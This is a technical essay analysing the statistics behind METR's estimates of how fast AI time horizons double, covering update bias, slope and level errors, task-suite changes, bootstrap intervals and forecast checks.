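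METR considers none of the numbers robust. It used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but the judgment can't then be used as evidence about the trend, because it was partly based on the trend.

### Updating a trend just after a record

Analysts are most likely to recalculate a trend when a new model does surprisingly well. Updating only after large jumps makes growth look faster than it is. If analysts updated after every record, large and small jumps would balance out over time.

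Suppose the jumps between records are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, and an analyst updates only when the latest jump is above average. That last jump is then 0.8s too large on average, so a jump-only growth rate based on m jumps is too high by a fraction of

0.8s / (mμ)

If s is half of μ, the overestimate is 4% with ten jumps, 10% with four and 40% with one. Recalculating on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter, removes this source of bias. Random measurement error makes the overestimate larger, because a model whose capability is measured too high is also more likely to prompt an update.

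The end date matters most when a growth rate is calculated from a single jump. akimakimov calculated a "local" doubling time of 49 days from the rise between GPT-5.2's horizon of 394 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's original 870 minutes, 56 days later. Applying METR's correction to Claude Opus 4.6 alone raises the doubling time to 65 days, and using its horizon from private tasks instead raises it to more than 400. The same post gives a much more stable figure of about 100 days for the whole period since 2024.

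An unexpectedly high record can justify raising a forecast without changing the estimated doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's January 2026 forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th–80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Weeks after the forecast, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the author concluded that the forecast had been too low. Growth from 12 hours at METR's slow long-run pace, one doubling every 196 days, would give 38 hours by the end of the year, which is near the top of the forecast range even without any acceleration. But starting from the private-task horizon of 7.2 hours, the same pace gives 23 hours, almost the same as the original forecast.

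Adding newer models also changes estimates of how much the rise in Anthropic's capability index has sped up. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares a ratio of about 1.7, from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, with a later figure of about 1.9 that includes newer internal models. Internal models can be months ahead of public ones. If most of the earlier points are public models dated by their release, adding internal models at the end steepens the line even if Anthropic's real pace hasn't changed.

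Waiting for more data can also leave an analyst with a wrong estimate, because some early signs of acceleration turn out to be right. METR's first hint of a faster pace in 2024 was based on only six data points, but *METR time horizons now 10x/year* describes METR's January 2026 update as confirming it. An analyst who ignored those six points would have kept using a seven-month doubling time for most of a year while horizons grew much faster. A reasonable compromise is to publish the new estimate beside the old one and choose between them after two or three more records.

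In 2018, OpenAI made a well-known estimate of growth in training compute, rather than capability, that did not last. It estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The data ended soon after AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from DeepMind that had set a record for training compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered more than 100 systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Over five years, compute would grow about 200,000x at the first pace and about 1,000x at the second. The end date explains only part of the difference, because the later study also included many systems that had not set records.

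## How errors in each measured point change the slope

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows or shrinks with capability does. Suppose the true horizon h follows the line log₂ h = a + bt, and the measured horizon is m = c·h^γ. Taking logs gives

log₂ m = log₂ c + γ log₂ h

= (log₂ c + γa) + γbt

The constant c only moves the line up or down, so it causes a level error. If γ is 1, that is the only error, and the estimated doubling time stays at 1/b. If γ is above 1, the horizons of strong AI models are too long relative to those of weak ones, which causes a slope error and shortens the estimated doubling time to 1/(γb).

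In the example below, four imaginary AI models come out six months apart, with horizons in minutes.

| AI model | True horizon | Every horizon tripled | Error growing from 1x to 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| C | 40 | 120 | 63 |
| D | 80 | 240 | 160 |
| Doubling time, months | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |

Tripling every AI model's horizon still gives the correct doubling time. The growing error makes the doubling time a quarter too short, even though it never exceeds a factor of two and is therefore smaller than the tripling for each model.

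The same drift changes the slope more in a short window. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa argues that an error correlated with task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the error doubles over that range, the doubling time is only 7% too short. If it doubles between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time is 13% too short, and if it doubles between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, 29% too short. Kwa's argument is therefore sound for the long-run trend but applies much less to estimates that start in 2024 or 2025.

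### Errors that mostly affect the level

Errors in level also affect long-range forecasts less than errors in doubling time do. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. With a doubling time of 218 days, AI models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would come 0.6 years later. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would come another 4.8 years later.

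Many common complaints about time horizons concern their level rather than their growth rate. METR says its human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it times know less about the task than someone who does similar work in their own job. Using the arithmetic mean of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25%. The choice of domain can also mainly affect the level. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, but similar exponential trends across domains.

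Kwa and colleagues also checked whether messy tasks, such as those with unclear goals or changing surroundings, show a different trend. They scored each task on 16 kinds of messiness, and each extra point lowered success rates by about eight percentage points compared with what task length alone predicted. But on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. This suggests that messiness lowers success rates without changing the slope, at least within the range tested. No task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

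An error that seems to shift every point by the same factor may actually vary with task length. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Three problems that took the maintainers five minutes took contractors 69 to 93 minutes, a ratio of 14 or more. One that took the maintainers 20 minutes took a contractor 113 minutes, a ratio of less than six. That contractor's fix was also poor. If the ratio falls as tasks get longer, horizons measured in maintainers' time would double faster than METR's do. Four problems are far too few to establish that trend, but a larger set of tasks shows a similar pattern.

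### A slope error in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from public software projects. Annotators sorted them into four groups by how long they thought an engineer would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or over four hours. When Kwa and colleagues used these estimates in place of measured human times, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 AI models on METR's own tasks.

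The ratio between horizons measured on METR's tasks and on SWE-bench Verified changes with capability. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks and 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. By December 2024, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. Least-squares fits to the six AI models that Kwa and colleagues compared give a doubling time of 155 days on METR's tasks and 70 days on SWE-bench Verified.

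To find the cause, METR timed contractors on a few of the problems. Four problems from the shortest group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 33 minutes, but the analysis had assumed 3.9 minutes. Two problems from the one-to-four-hour group averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The annotators' times were therefore about eight times too short for the easiest tasks and about right for longer ones. The short times lowered the estimated horizons of early AI models, which could do only easy tasks, and made later growth look faster.

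Six timings are too few for an exact correction. Applying them would make the "under 15 minutes" group longer than the 30 minutes assumed for the next group, which METR didn't time. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in definition. The annotators had in mind an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, while the contractors were new to it, and getting to know the code takes up a larger share of a short task. The doubling time could therefore really be shorter when tasks are measured in experienced engineers' minutes than in newcomers' minutes.

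Scoring can also bias the slope. When Kwa and colleagues tried giving partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought the resulting trend was too steep, because partial credit is more often available on long tasks, where it mainly helps the newest models.

### The change of task suite in January 2026

METR's January update shows how much a doubling time can change when only the tasks change. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of the 155 it kept. The added tasks had passed its quality checks since the original paper. The removed or revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat.

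METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two fits used slightly different sets of AI models, but this is not the main cause, because most of the fall remains when the same seven models are fitted on both suites, as in the table. The last column gives each model's share of the change in slope, which is its change in log horizon multiplied by its least-squares weight.

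| AI model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change | Share of change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | 29% |
| GPT-4, November version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5 | −46% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% | 1% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% | 5% |
| Doubling time, days | 165 | 131 | | |

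These seven AI models reproduce both of METR's figures. Nearly three quarters of the extra speed comes from shorter time horizons for the three oldest models, which lower the starting point, even though GPT-5's increase is more striking.

METR attributes only a small part of the changes to its new evaluation software. It tested the original GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, so the software can't explain the 35% fall in that model's horizon. The change for GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because either the new tasks or the new software alone would have cut its horizon from 9.2 minutes to about 6.

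Adding new tasks changes some models' horizons more than others, because a model's horizon depends mainly on the tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Adding tasks that take a few minutes but are unusually hard for their length shortens GPT-4's horizon but barely affects GPT-5's, because GPT-5 still solves most of them. Adding tasks that take several hours but are unusually easy for their length lengthens GPT-5's horizon but barely affects GPT-4's, because GPT-4 would fail them anyway. Adding both kinds of task therefore makes the trend steeper.

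METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a slightly different underlying trend. It says this is natural when a suite changes without a rigid rule for selecting tasks. On this view, the doubling times of 165 and 131 days estimate two different quantities, so both could be correct. METR considers the new suite better overall and accepts the change in what it measures.

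The old estimate's 95% interval, 129 to 211 days, barely includes the new figure. METR notes that this interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. About two thirds of the new suite came from the old one, so chance alone should have changed the result less than the interval suggests. The new figure is the better estimate for METR's current suite because METR repaired faulty tasks and doubled the number of long ones. But for an analyst who wants the pace of AI progress on software work in general, the 34-day difference is a warning about how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks.

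### Why analysis choices affect the newest AI models most

In its March 2026 note, METR kept the test results fixed and varied the analysis, starting with the mistake that had lengthened recent horizons. METR's code included a penalty on β, the steepness of its fitted success curves. Such penalties, called regularisation, are meant to keep fits from following noise too closely, but this one was strong enough to make the curves too shallow and distort the horizons.

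A shallower success curve lengthens the estimated 50% time horizons of strong AI models and shortens those of weak ones, which steepens the trend. Suppose a strong model succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% at 7.9 hours if β is 0.7, and at 9.9 hours if β is 0.6. Now suppose a weak model succeeds 20% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Its horizon is 3.8 minutes if β is 0.7, and 3.0 minutes if β is 0.6.

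Correcting the mistake should therefore lengthen the doubling time, but probably only slightly. If the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both fell by the full 20%, the doubling time for the seven AI models would rise from 131 to 136 days. On the site *Old/New*, Poleg lists METR's fitted doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, based on a results file that includes newer AI models. Strong results from those newer models seem to have roughly offset the correction.

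Horizon estimates for the strongest AI models remain sensitive to the choice of curve because they lie near the end of the suite's range of task lengths. METR tried 11 alternatives to its standard fit. Some gave every AI model's curve the same steepness or assumed that even the best models sometimes fail trivial tasks. Others replaced the logistic curve with a different shape or used a moving average. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were shorter than the standard fit's 12 hours. The largest reduction from the standard estimate for recent AI models was about 35%.

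METR then tested how well each method predicted results on families of similar tasks left out of the fit. Giving every AI model the same steepness worked best, but several other methods did about as well as the standard one. The test gives good reason to doubt the standard horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't establish which estimate should replace it.

Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) used METR's data to study whether AI models become more likely to fail as a task goes on, and found that the result on the new suite depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

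Random errors in human times don't necessarily cancel out at the top of the suite. A task recorded as taking 16 hours could be an 8-hour task that METR overestimated or a 32-hour task that it underestimated. The suite has very few tasks as long as 32 hours, so an overestimate is more likely. This makes the newest models' 50% horizons too long. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that random noise had little effect on the trend, and METR's March results show the same for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The problem became serious only as horizons approached the length of the longest tasks.

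METR's researchers estimated this effect with simulation extrapolation. They added random noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% reduction. The estimate is rough, since doubling the noise in simulations sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

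As a simpler check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent models' time horizons by only 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't fully explain why those horizons are so long.

The table shows least-squares refits of the trend after changing only Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. One window contains the five record-setting models used earlier, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the other adds GPT-4, its November version and GPT-4o.

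| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon, hours | Doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, days | Doubling time from GPT-4, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12.0 | 109 | 125 |
| 35% reduction from another success curve | 7.8 | 127 | 130 |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 | 128 | 130 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 | 149 | 134 |

Every adjustment slows the measured growth, and the estimate since Claude 3.7 Sonnet changes far more than the estimate since GPT-4. With a horizon of 12 hours, growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks faster than growth since GPT-4. Below about eight hours the difference nearly disappears, and at 5.3 hours it reverses. These data are weak evidence of a further acceleration in early 2026, because that result depends on one uncertain horizon. They are much stronger evidence that growth since GPT-4 has been faster than METR's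 long-run doubling time of 196 days, since none of the adjustments brings the doubling time close to that.

The reductions partly correct the same error, so applying them one after another would overcorrect. The noise adjustment lowered METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.6 under its standard fit, but only from about 8.4 to 7.9 under the fit with a shared steepness. METR expects all of these changes to matter less than the choice of tasks.

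Leaving failed human attempts out of the human times creates a bias in the opposite direction. It tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed longer often give up. The effect is largest on long tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time. Kwa and colleagues thought it might lead them to underestimate the pace of progress. METR didn't correct for it in its March note, so the adjustments in the table may understate the newest AI models' abilities.

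Many of the same changes have the opposite effect on 80% horizons. When failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, a strong model's 50% horizon gets longer but its 80% horizon gets shorter. Alternative curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas found that replacing the logistic curve lengthened the doubling time for 50% horizons but shortened it for 80% horizons, from 121 days to 111. Noise in the human times lowers 80% horizons for AI models of all strengths, so much of that error affects the trend's level rather than its slope.

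### Whether every doubling is equally hard

Even if human times were measured perfectly, each doubling of time would not add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated model abilities and task difficulties together from the results of 26 AI models. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the log of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

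Let A be an AI model's ability, H its log₂ horizon and f(H) the typical difficulty of tasks of that length. At the 50% horizon, ability roughly matches difficulty, so A = f(H). If ability improves over time, then

dH/dt = (dA/dt) / f′(H)

Where the difficulty curve is flat, f′ is small, and a slight gain in ability lengthens the horizon a great deal.

Suppose ability improves at a constant rate that normally doubles the horizon every 200 days, but f′ is only a quarter of its usual value between 2 and 30 minutes, so the horizon doubles every 50 days in that range. Going from one minute to four hours takes about 995 days, an average of 126 days per doubling, but the last three doublings, from 30 minutes to four hours, take 200 days each. An analyst who extended the average would forecast progress that is much too fast. A chart of the horizons would show growth speeding up at 2 minutes and slowing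 down at 30, although ability improved steadily.

Nguyen and Fithian's horizon estimates predicted held-out results better than their baseline, a version of METR's logistic method with a shared steepness, on all 12 of their measures. The largest improvements were for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals, so the flat stretch affects the horizons of individual AI models as well as the trend.

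It matters less for METR's published doubling time, because METR's logistic method fits one straight-line relationship to the whole suite and doesn't follow the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian found that their rescaled ability scores almost exactly reproduced METR's horizons for frontier AI models, with an R-squared of 0.996. If the log₂ horizons have a standard deviation of about three doublings, that R-squared implies a typical difference of only about 0.2 doublings. Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons matched METR's less closely.

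METR's plot therefore works well as a chart of ability, even where its minutes are inaccurate. Each doubling corresponds to roughly the same gain in ability, including the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes. An easy stretch for AI models is thus a less likely explanation for the fast published pace since 2024, because METR's horizons mostly don't follow the flat part of the difficulty curve. However, Nguyen and Fithian argue that if difficulty is non-linear in log human time, METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons.

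The close match also depends on the current suite. A straight line was accurate enough overall because the flat stretch is short and an AI model's ability score is based on its results across every task. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than METR's present limit of about 30 hours could include another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. Steady gains in ability would then produce a different doubling time in hours, and METR's straight-line method would not show why. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the relationship between human time and difficulty alongside the horizons whenever a suite's developers add longer tasks.

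## Uncertainty intervals and robustness checks

A published doubling time often comes with a 95% interval, but the interval reflects only the kinds of error that the analyst allowed to vary, so the true pace could be less certain to fall inside it than the 95% suggests. METR's 131-day estimate for AI models since 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which covers two of the six uncertainties in the table.

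| Source of uncertainty | What could have been different | In METR's interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of tasks | Other tasks of the same kind might suit some AI models better | Yes |
| Repeated runs | An AI model might do better or worse on a second attempt | Yes |
| Sample of AI models | Developers might have released other models, or METR might have tested others | No |
| Shape of the curve | Growth might not be exponential | No |
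| Window | The fit might have started or ended on another date | No |
| The future | The pace might change | No |

METR gives no interval at all for its 89-day estimate since 2024, although that figure comes from fewer AI models and a shorter window.

### METR's hierarchical bootstrap

The best way to measure how much the doubling time depends on the tasks would be to write hundreds of new task suites and test every AI model on each. A bootstrap approximates this with much less work by drawing tasks at random from the existing suite. Tasks are drawn with replacement, so some appear several times in a new sample and others not at all.

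METR's version has three levels, and for a doubling time it works like this:

1. Draw task families with replacement until there are as many as in the real suite, which has 79. A typical draw misses about 37% of the families.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
3. For each task drawn, draw with replacement from the AI model's attempts at it, usually eight.
4. Refit each AI model's success curve to the new sample, which gives a new time horizon.
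5. Fit a line through the new horizons and record its doubling time.
6. Repeat the whole process thousands of times (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 samples), then discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

METR draws task families first because tasks in a family resemble each other. For example, one family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an AI model that can make one can probably make another. If METR drew individual tasks directly, it would count these as independent evidence and the interval would be too narrow. For the same reason, METR weights each task by the inverse square root of its family's size when it fits the success curves.

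The bootstrap code also needs checking. Kwa and colleagues tested AI models on real software problems from METR's code, one of which was a note that the bootstrap did not reweight runs. By March 2026, METR was recalculating the weights for every sample.

The third level adds little information because repeated runs mostly give the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that all of an AI model's attempts at a task would agree about 60% of the time if each were an independent draw at the fitted success rate. In METR's data, they agree 83% of the time. Eight successes on one task are therefore much weaker evidence than single successes on eight unrelated tasks. Adding new task families would narrow METR's interval more than running the existing tasks more often.

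### Errors that AI models share

Each bootstrap sample for the slope has to use the same tasks for every AI model. Drawing separate tasks for each model would remove the strong correlation between the models' errors.

METR draws separately for each AI model when it calculates the intervals for single models. Those intervals correctly describe each model's horizon, but an analyst can't combine them into an interval for the doubling time without knowing how the errors are correlated. The correlation can make that interval much wider or much narrower. The table uses the seven record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 that reproduce METR's doubling time of 131 days, with an assumed standard error of half a doubling for each log horizon, about what METR's intervals imply.

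| How the AI models share errors | 95% interval for the doubling time, days |
|---|---|
| All seven have the same error | No width, since the slope doesn't change |
| Each has its own independent error | 114–153 |
| The three older models have one error and the four newer ones another | 105–173 |

METR's interval of 107 to 161 days lies between the last two rows, though the comparison is rough because METR had 11 record-setting models. A mixture of the two is plausible. The three older models, all versions of GPT-4, have horizons of a few minutes, so their estimates depend on much the same short tasks. Estimates for the four newer ones depend on tasks of one hour or more. If the short tasks in the suite are too hard and the long ones too easy, the older models will all look too weak and the newer ones too strong. METR's change of suite in January 2026 shifted the horizons in this pattern,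 lowering them for all three older models and raising them for all four newer ones.

Errors shared by only one end of the series can therefore make the slope less certain than independent errors would.

### Why the interval is lopsided

Least squares estimates the slope b, and a typical 95% interval for it extends the same distance w on each side. The doubling time is the inverse of the slope, so its interval runs from

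1/(b + w) to 1/(b − w)

The second distance from the estimate is always larger than the first, and it grows without limit as w approaches b. The table shows this for a slope of two doublings a year.

| Interval for the slope, doublings a year | Doubling time, months | Interval for the doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 6 | 4.8 to 8 |
| 1 to 3 | 6 | 4 to 12 |
| 0.5 to 3.5 | 6 | 3.4 to 24 |
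| 0 to 4 | 6 | 3 to no upper limit |
| −0.5 to 4.5 | 6 | 2.7 to no upper limit, and decline is possible |

The data in the last two rows are compatible with no growth, in which case there is no doubling time. The jump-only estimate since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has this problem. An analyst can then report only a lower limit on the doubling time, such as "at least 2.7 months", or give just the interval for the slope.

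Because of the same inversion, the average of several doubling times differs from the doubling time implied by the average slope. If slopes of one and three doublings a year are equally likely, the average slope is two, which gives a doubling time of six months. The two doubling times are 12 and 4 months, and they average eight. In a bootstrap, a few samples with slopes near zero can produce doubling times of decades and make the average useless. Percentiles avoid this problem as long as every slope is positive, because inversion then only reverses the order of the slopes. The safest approach is to compute the percentiles of the slope first and then convert them to doubling times.

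METR's intervals can be lopsided in either direction. The interval for models since 2023 extends 30 days above the estimated doubling time and 24 below it, as expected from the formula. But the interval for the long-run estimate of 207 days from Kwa and colleagues is 166 to 240 days, which extends further towards fast growth. The corresponding slopes range from 14% below the estimate to 25% above it. Uncertainty about the newest horizons probably contributes to this. On the old suite, for example, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from a horizon 2.6 times shorter than the estimate to one 4.4 times as long. A bootstrap captures this asymmetry, which the textbook formula for the standard error would miss.

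### METR's sensitivity analysis

In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues looked at how several sources of error affect a forecast, the date when AI models reach a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours). For each source, they changed the data at random 10,000 times, refitted the trend and recorded the date it gave. They varied:

- the tasks, by bootstrap
- the runs, by bootstrap
- the AI models, by bootstrap
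- the analysis, using ten combinations of settings, with and without the weighting for task families and with different strengths of the penalty on the success curves
- the human times, by multiplying the length of every task by a random factor drawn from the observed spread between people

The central date for reaching a one-month horizon is mid-2029, and 80% of the results fall within a range about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues' summary gives this range as mid-2028 to mid-2030, although their introduction extends it to mid-2031. The range is fairly narrow because, in their analysis, horizons on these tasks are unlikely to double much more slowly than once every eight months. One month is only 6.5 doublings from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, so adding ten days to the doubling time delays the date by about two months.

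Resampling the AI models as well as the tasks and runs improves the interval, but a bootstrap works poorly with so few models. With 12 frontier models, about 35% of the samples leave out GPT-2, the model with the most leverage, and others include it two or three times. With the seven models used above, only 1,716 different samples are possible, so most of 10,000 draws repeat earlier ones.

The random factors applied to the human times largely cancel out because each task gets its own. They therefore don't test the effect of overestimating the times for all the long tasks, which would change the slope.

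Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty lies outside the analysis, in possible changes to the trend and in whether the results carry over to real work. A faster trend soon became important. At the pace METR measured for models since 2023, the horizon would reach one month in September 2027, well before the 80% range begins. The range reasonably described how precisely the data determined a single long-run trend line, but it was too narrow as a forecast.

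In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR gave a statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the acceleration in Anthropic's capability index, and a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for how much faster the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could make the estimate too low.

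A judged range like this is less precise than a bootstrap, but it can account for problems that resampling the data would not reveal. Its weakness is that readers have to trust the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have little else to rely on.

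### Leaving out one AI model at a time

Some of the missing uncertainties are easy to explore, and the seven-model estimate of 131 days serves as an example. The first check removes one AI model at a time and refits the line to the rest.

| AI model removed | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|
| None | 131 |
| GPT-4 | 104 |
| GPT-4, November version | 137 |
| GPT-4o | 137 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 130 |
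| o3 | 133 |
| GPT-5 | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 133 |

GPT-4 is the only model that changes the estimated growth rate much. It has a leverage of 0.56 and lies 1.2 doublings above the fitted line, so including it raises the early end of the line and makes the estimated growth slower. The newest models have little effect because the recent points all lie close to the same line.

A strict version of this check would reapply the record rule after each removal, because removing one record-setter can make another model a record-setter. Without o3, for example, Claude Opus 4 sets a record with its horizon of 101 minutes. Including it leaves the doubling time unchanged at 133 days.

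The range of 104 to 137 days is not a confidence interval. Each refit keeps six of the seven models, so the results resemble each other far more than estimates from seven new sets of models would. This is also true of AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for hacking tasks. A method called the jackknife corrects for the overlap. If b₍ᵢ₎ is the slope without model i and b̄ is the average of these slopes, then

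standard error of b = √( ((n − 1)/n) × Σ(b₍ᵢ₎ − b̄)² )

For the seven models, the jackknife standard error is 25% of the slope, compared with 14% from the ordinary least-squares formula. The jackknife figure is larger mainly because removing GPT-4 changes the slope so much. Both estimates are rough with so few points, but even the smaller one gives a 95% interval of 96 to 206 days for the doubling time, twice as wide as METR's. Using METR's fuller set of models would narrow the interval.

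It is better to report both intervals, and state what was varied to compute each one, than to simply add them together. The scatter around the line already contains some of the error from the choice of tasks, so adding the two would count that part twice.

### Trying other curves and other definitions

Another check fits several curves to the same seven models and tests them on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours.

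| Curve | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6, hours | Error, doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in minutes | 4.1 | 1.6 too low |
| Exponential | 7.0 | 0.8 too low |
| Quadratic on the log scale | 18.2 | 0.6 too high |

The straight line in minutes is clearly the worst, and it even gives the original GPT-4 a horizon of minus 61 minutes. The exponential and the accelerating curve are both close, and the measured horizon falls between their predictions. The accelerating curve is slightly closer, but it would lose that advantage if METR had used only its private tasks. On those, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 7.2 hours, almost exactly what the exponential predicts. Testing on one withheld model isn't enough to choose between two decent curves, though it can rule out a poor one. Even Epoch AI's much larger test on later data left several curves plausible.

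Analysts also check a 50% trend against the 80% trend, as Kwa and colleagues did. The close agreement they found is less impressive than it looks. Under METR's logistic curve, the 80% horizon is

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If every AI model had the same β, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two doubling times would have to be equal. The comparison therefore tests only whether β has stayed roughly constant. In a January 2026 note, METR acknowledges that the two are not fully independent estimates, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. An AI model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon, since those extra successes make the whole curve shallower.

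Checks on the human times are more independent, because every horizon depends on those times. Kwa and colleagues used the fastest successful human time for each task, then the slowest. In other checks, they removed the eight-hour machine-learning tasks or replaced release dates with estimated training dates. They found their results largely unchanged, although they ran these checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis.

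ErnestScribbler went further and carried the uncertainty in human times through every stage of the calculation. The doubling time barely changed, but single horizons were less robust:

- Including the uncertainty widened the intervals for horizons by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts as well as successful ones raised horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

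The contrast strongly supports the view that errors in human times mostly affect the level of the trend. One possible bias remains untested because METR has not published the necessary data. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, their speed would make those tasks look shorter than they are for everyone else. The newest AI models would then get horizons that are too short, and growth would look slower than it is.

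All of these checks reuse the same AI models, so an unlucky set of releases would affect every one of them.

### What one missed forecast shows

A forecast made before the result is known tests the whole estimate, including sources of error that an interval leaves out. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 60 minutes with METR's 207-day doubling time gives 191 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and the ends of the doubling time's 95% interval give 163 and 254 minutes. METR measured 719 minutes, closer to the 428 minutes that a four-month doubling time gives.

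The result is far outside the long-run interval, but that interval describes the average pace, not how far a single AI model can fall from the trend line. Models typically fall about 0.7 doublings from the long-run fit. The starting and final models can both be off by that much, so the typical error in the growth between them is about one doubling. The miss was 1.9 doublings, and chance alone would produce a miss at least that large about 5% of the time.

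That makes the long-run pace doubtful without ruling it out. With normally distributed errors of this size, the measured horizon is nearly five times as likely under the four-month pace as under the 207-day pace. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give the four-month pace a probability of about 83%. If METR's horizon from private tasks is the right one, it is only twice as likely under the four-month pace, and that probability falls to 67%.

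GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also beat the slow forecast, but they aren't two more independent tests, because all three forecasts start from the same low point.

An interval meant for the next AI model needs to include the scatter around the line. For a new model at date x, the standard error of the forecast is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

where s is the typical miss of the fitted points. The 1 inside the root is the new model's own deviation, the second term comes from uncertainty in the height of the line, and the third comes from uncertainty in its slope. For the seven-model line and Claude Opus 4.6, the central forecast is 7.0 hours and the 95% interval runs from 53 minutes to about 54 hours. Varying only the slope, between the ends of METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 4.3 to 12.4 hours. The measured 12 hours is comfortably inside the wide interval and only just inside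 the narrow one.

The wide interval is almost too wide to be useful, because seven points are too few to predict an eighth precisely. GPT-4 and GPT-4o lie far from the line on opposite sides and are the main reason s is large, so measuring more models from 2024 would help.

Forecasts can also overestimate progress when they are applied to different work. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal OpenAI data on real research tasks. He finds that the 80% horizon on those tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is a reason for caution when forecasting what AI will do in a company, but it is weaker evidence against METR's doubling time, which describes tasks that a program can score.

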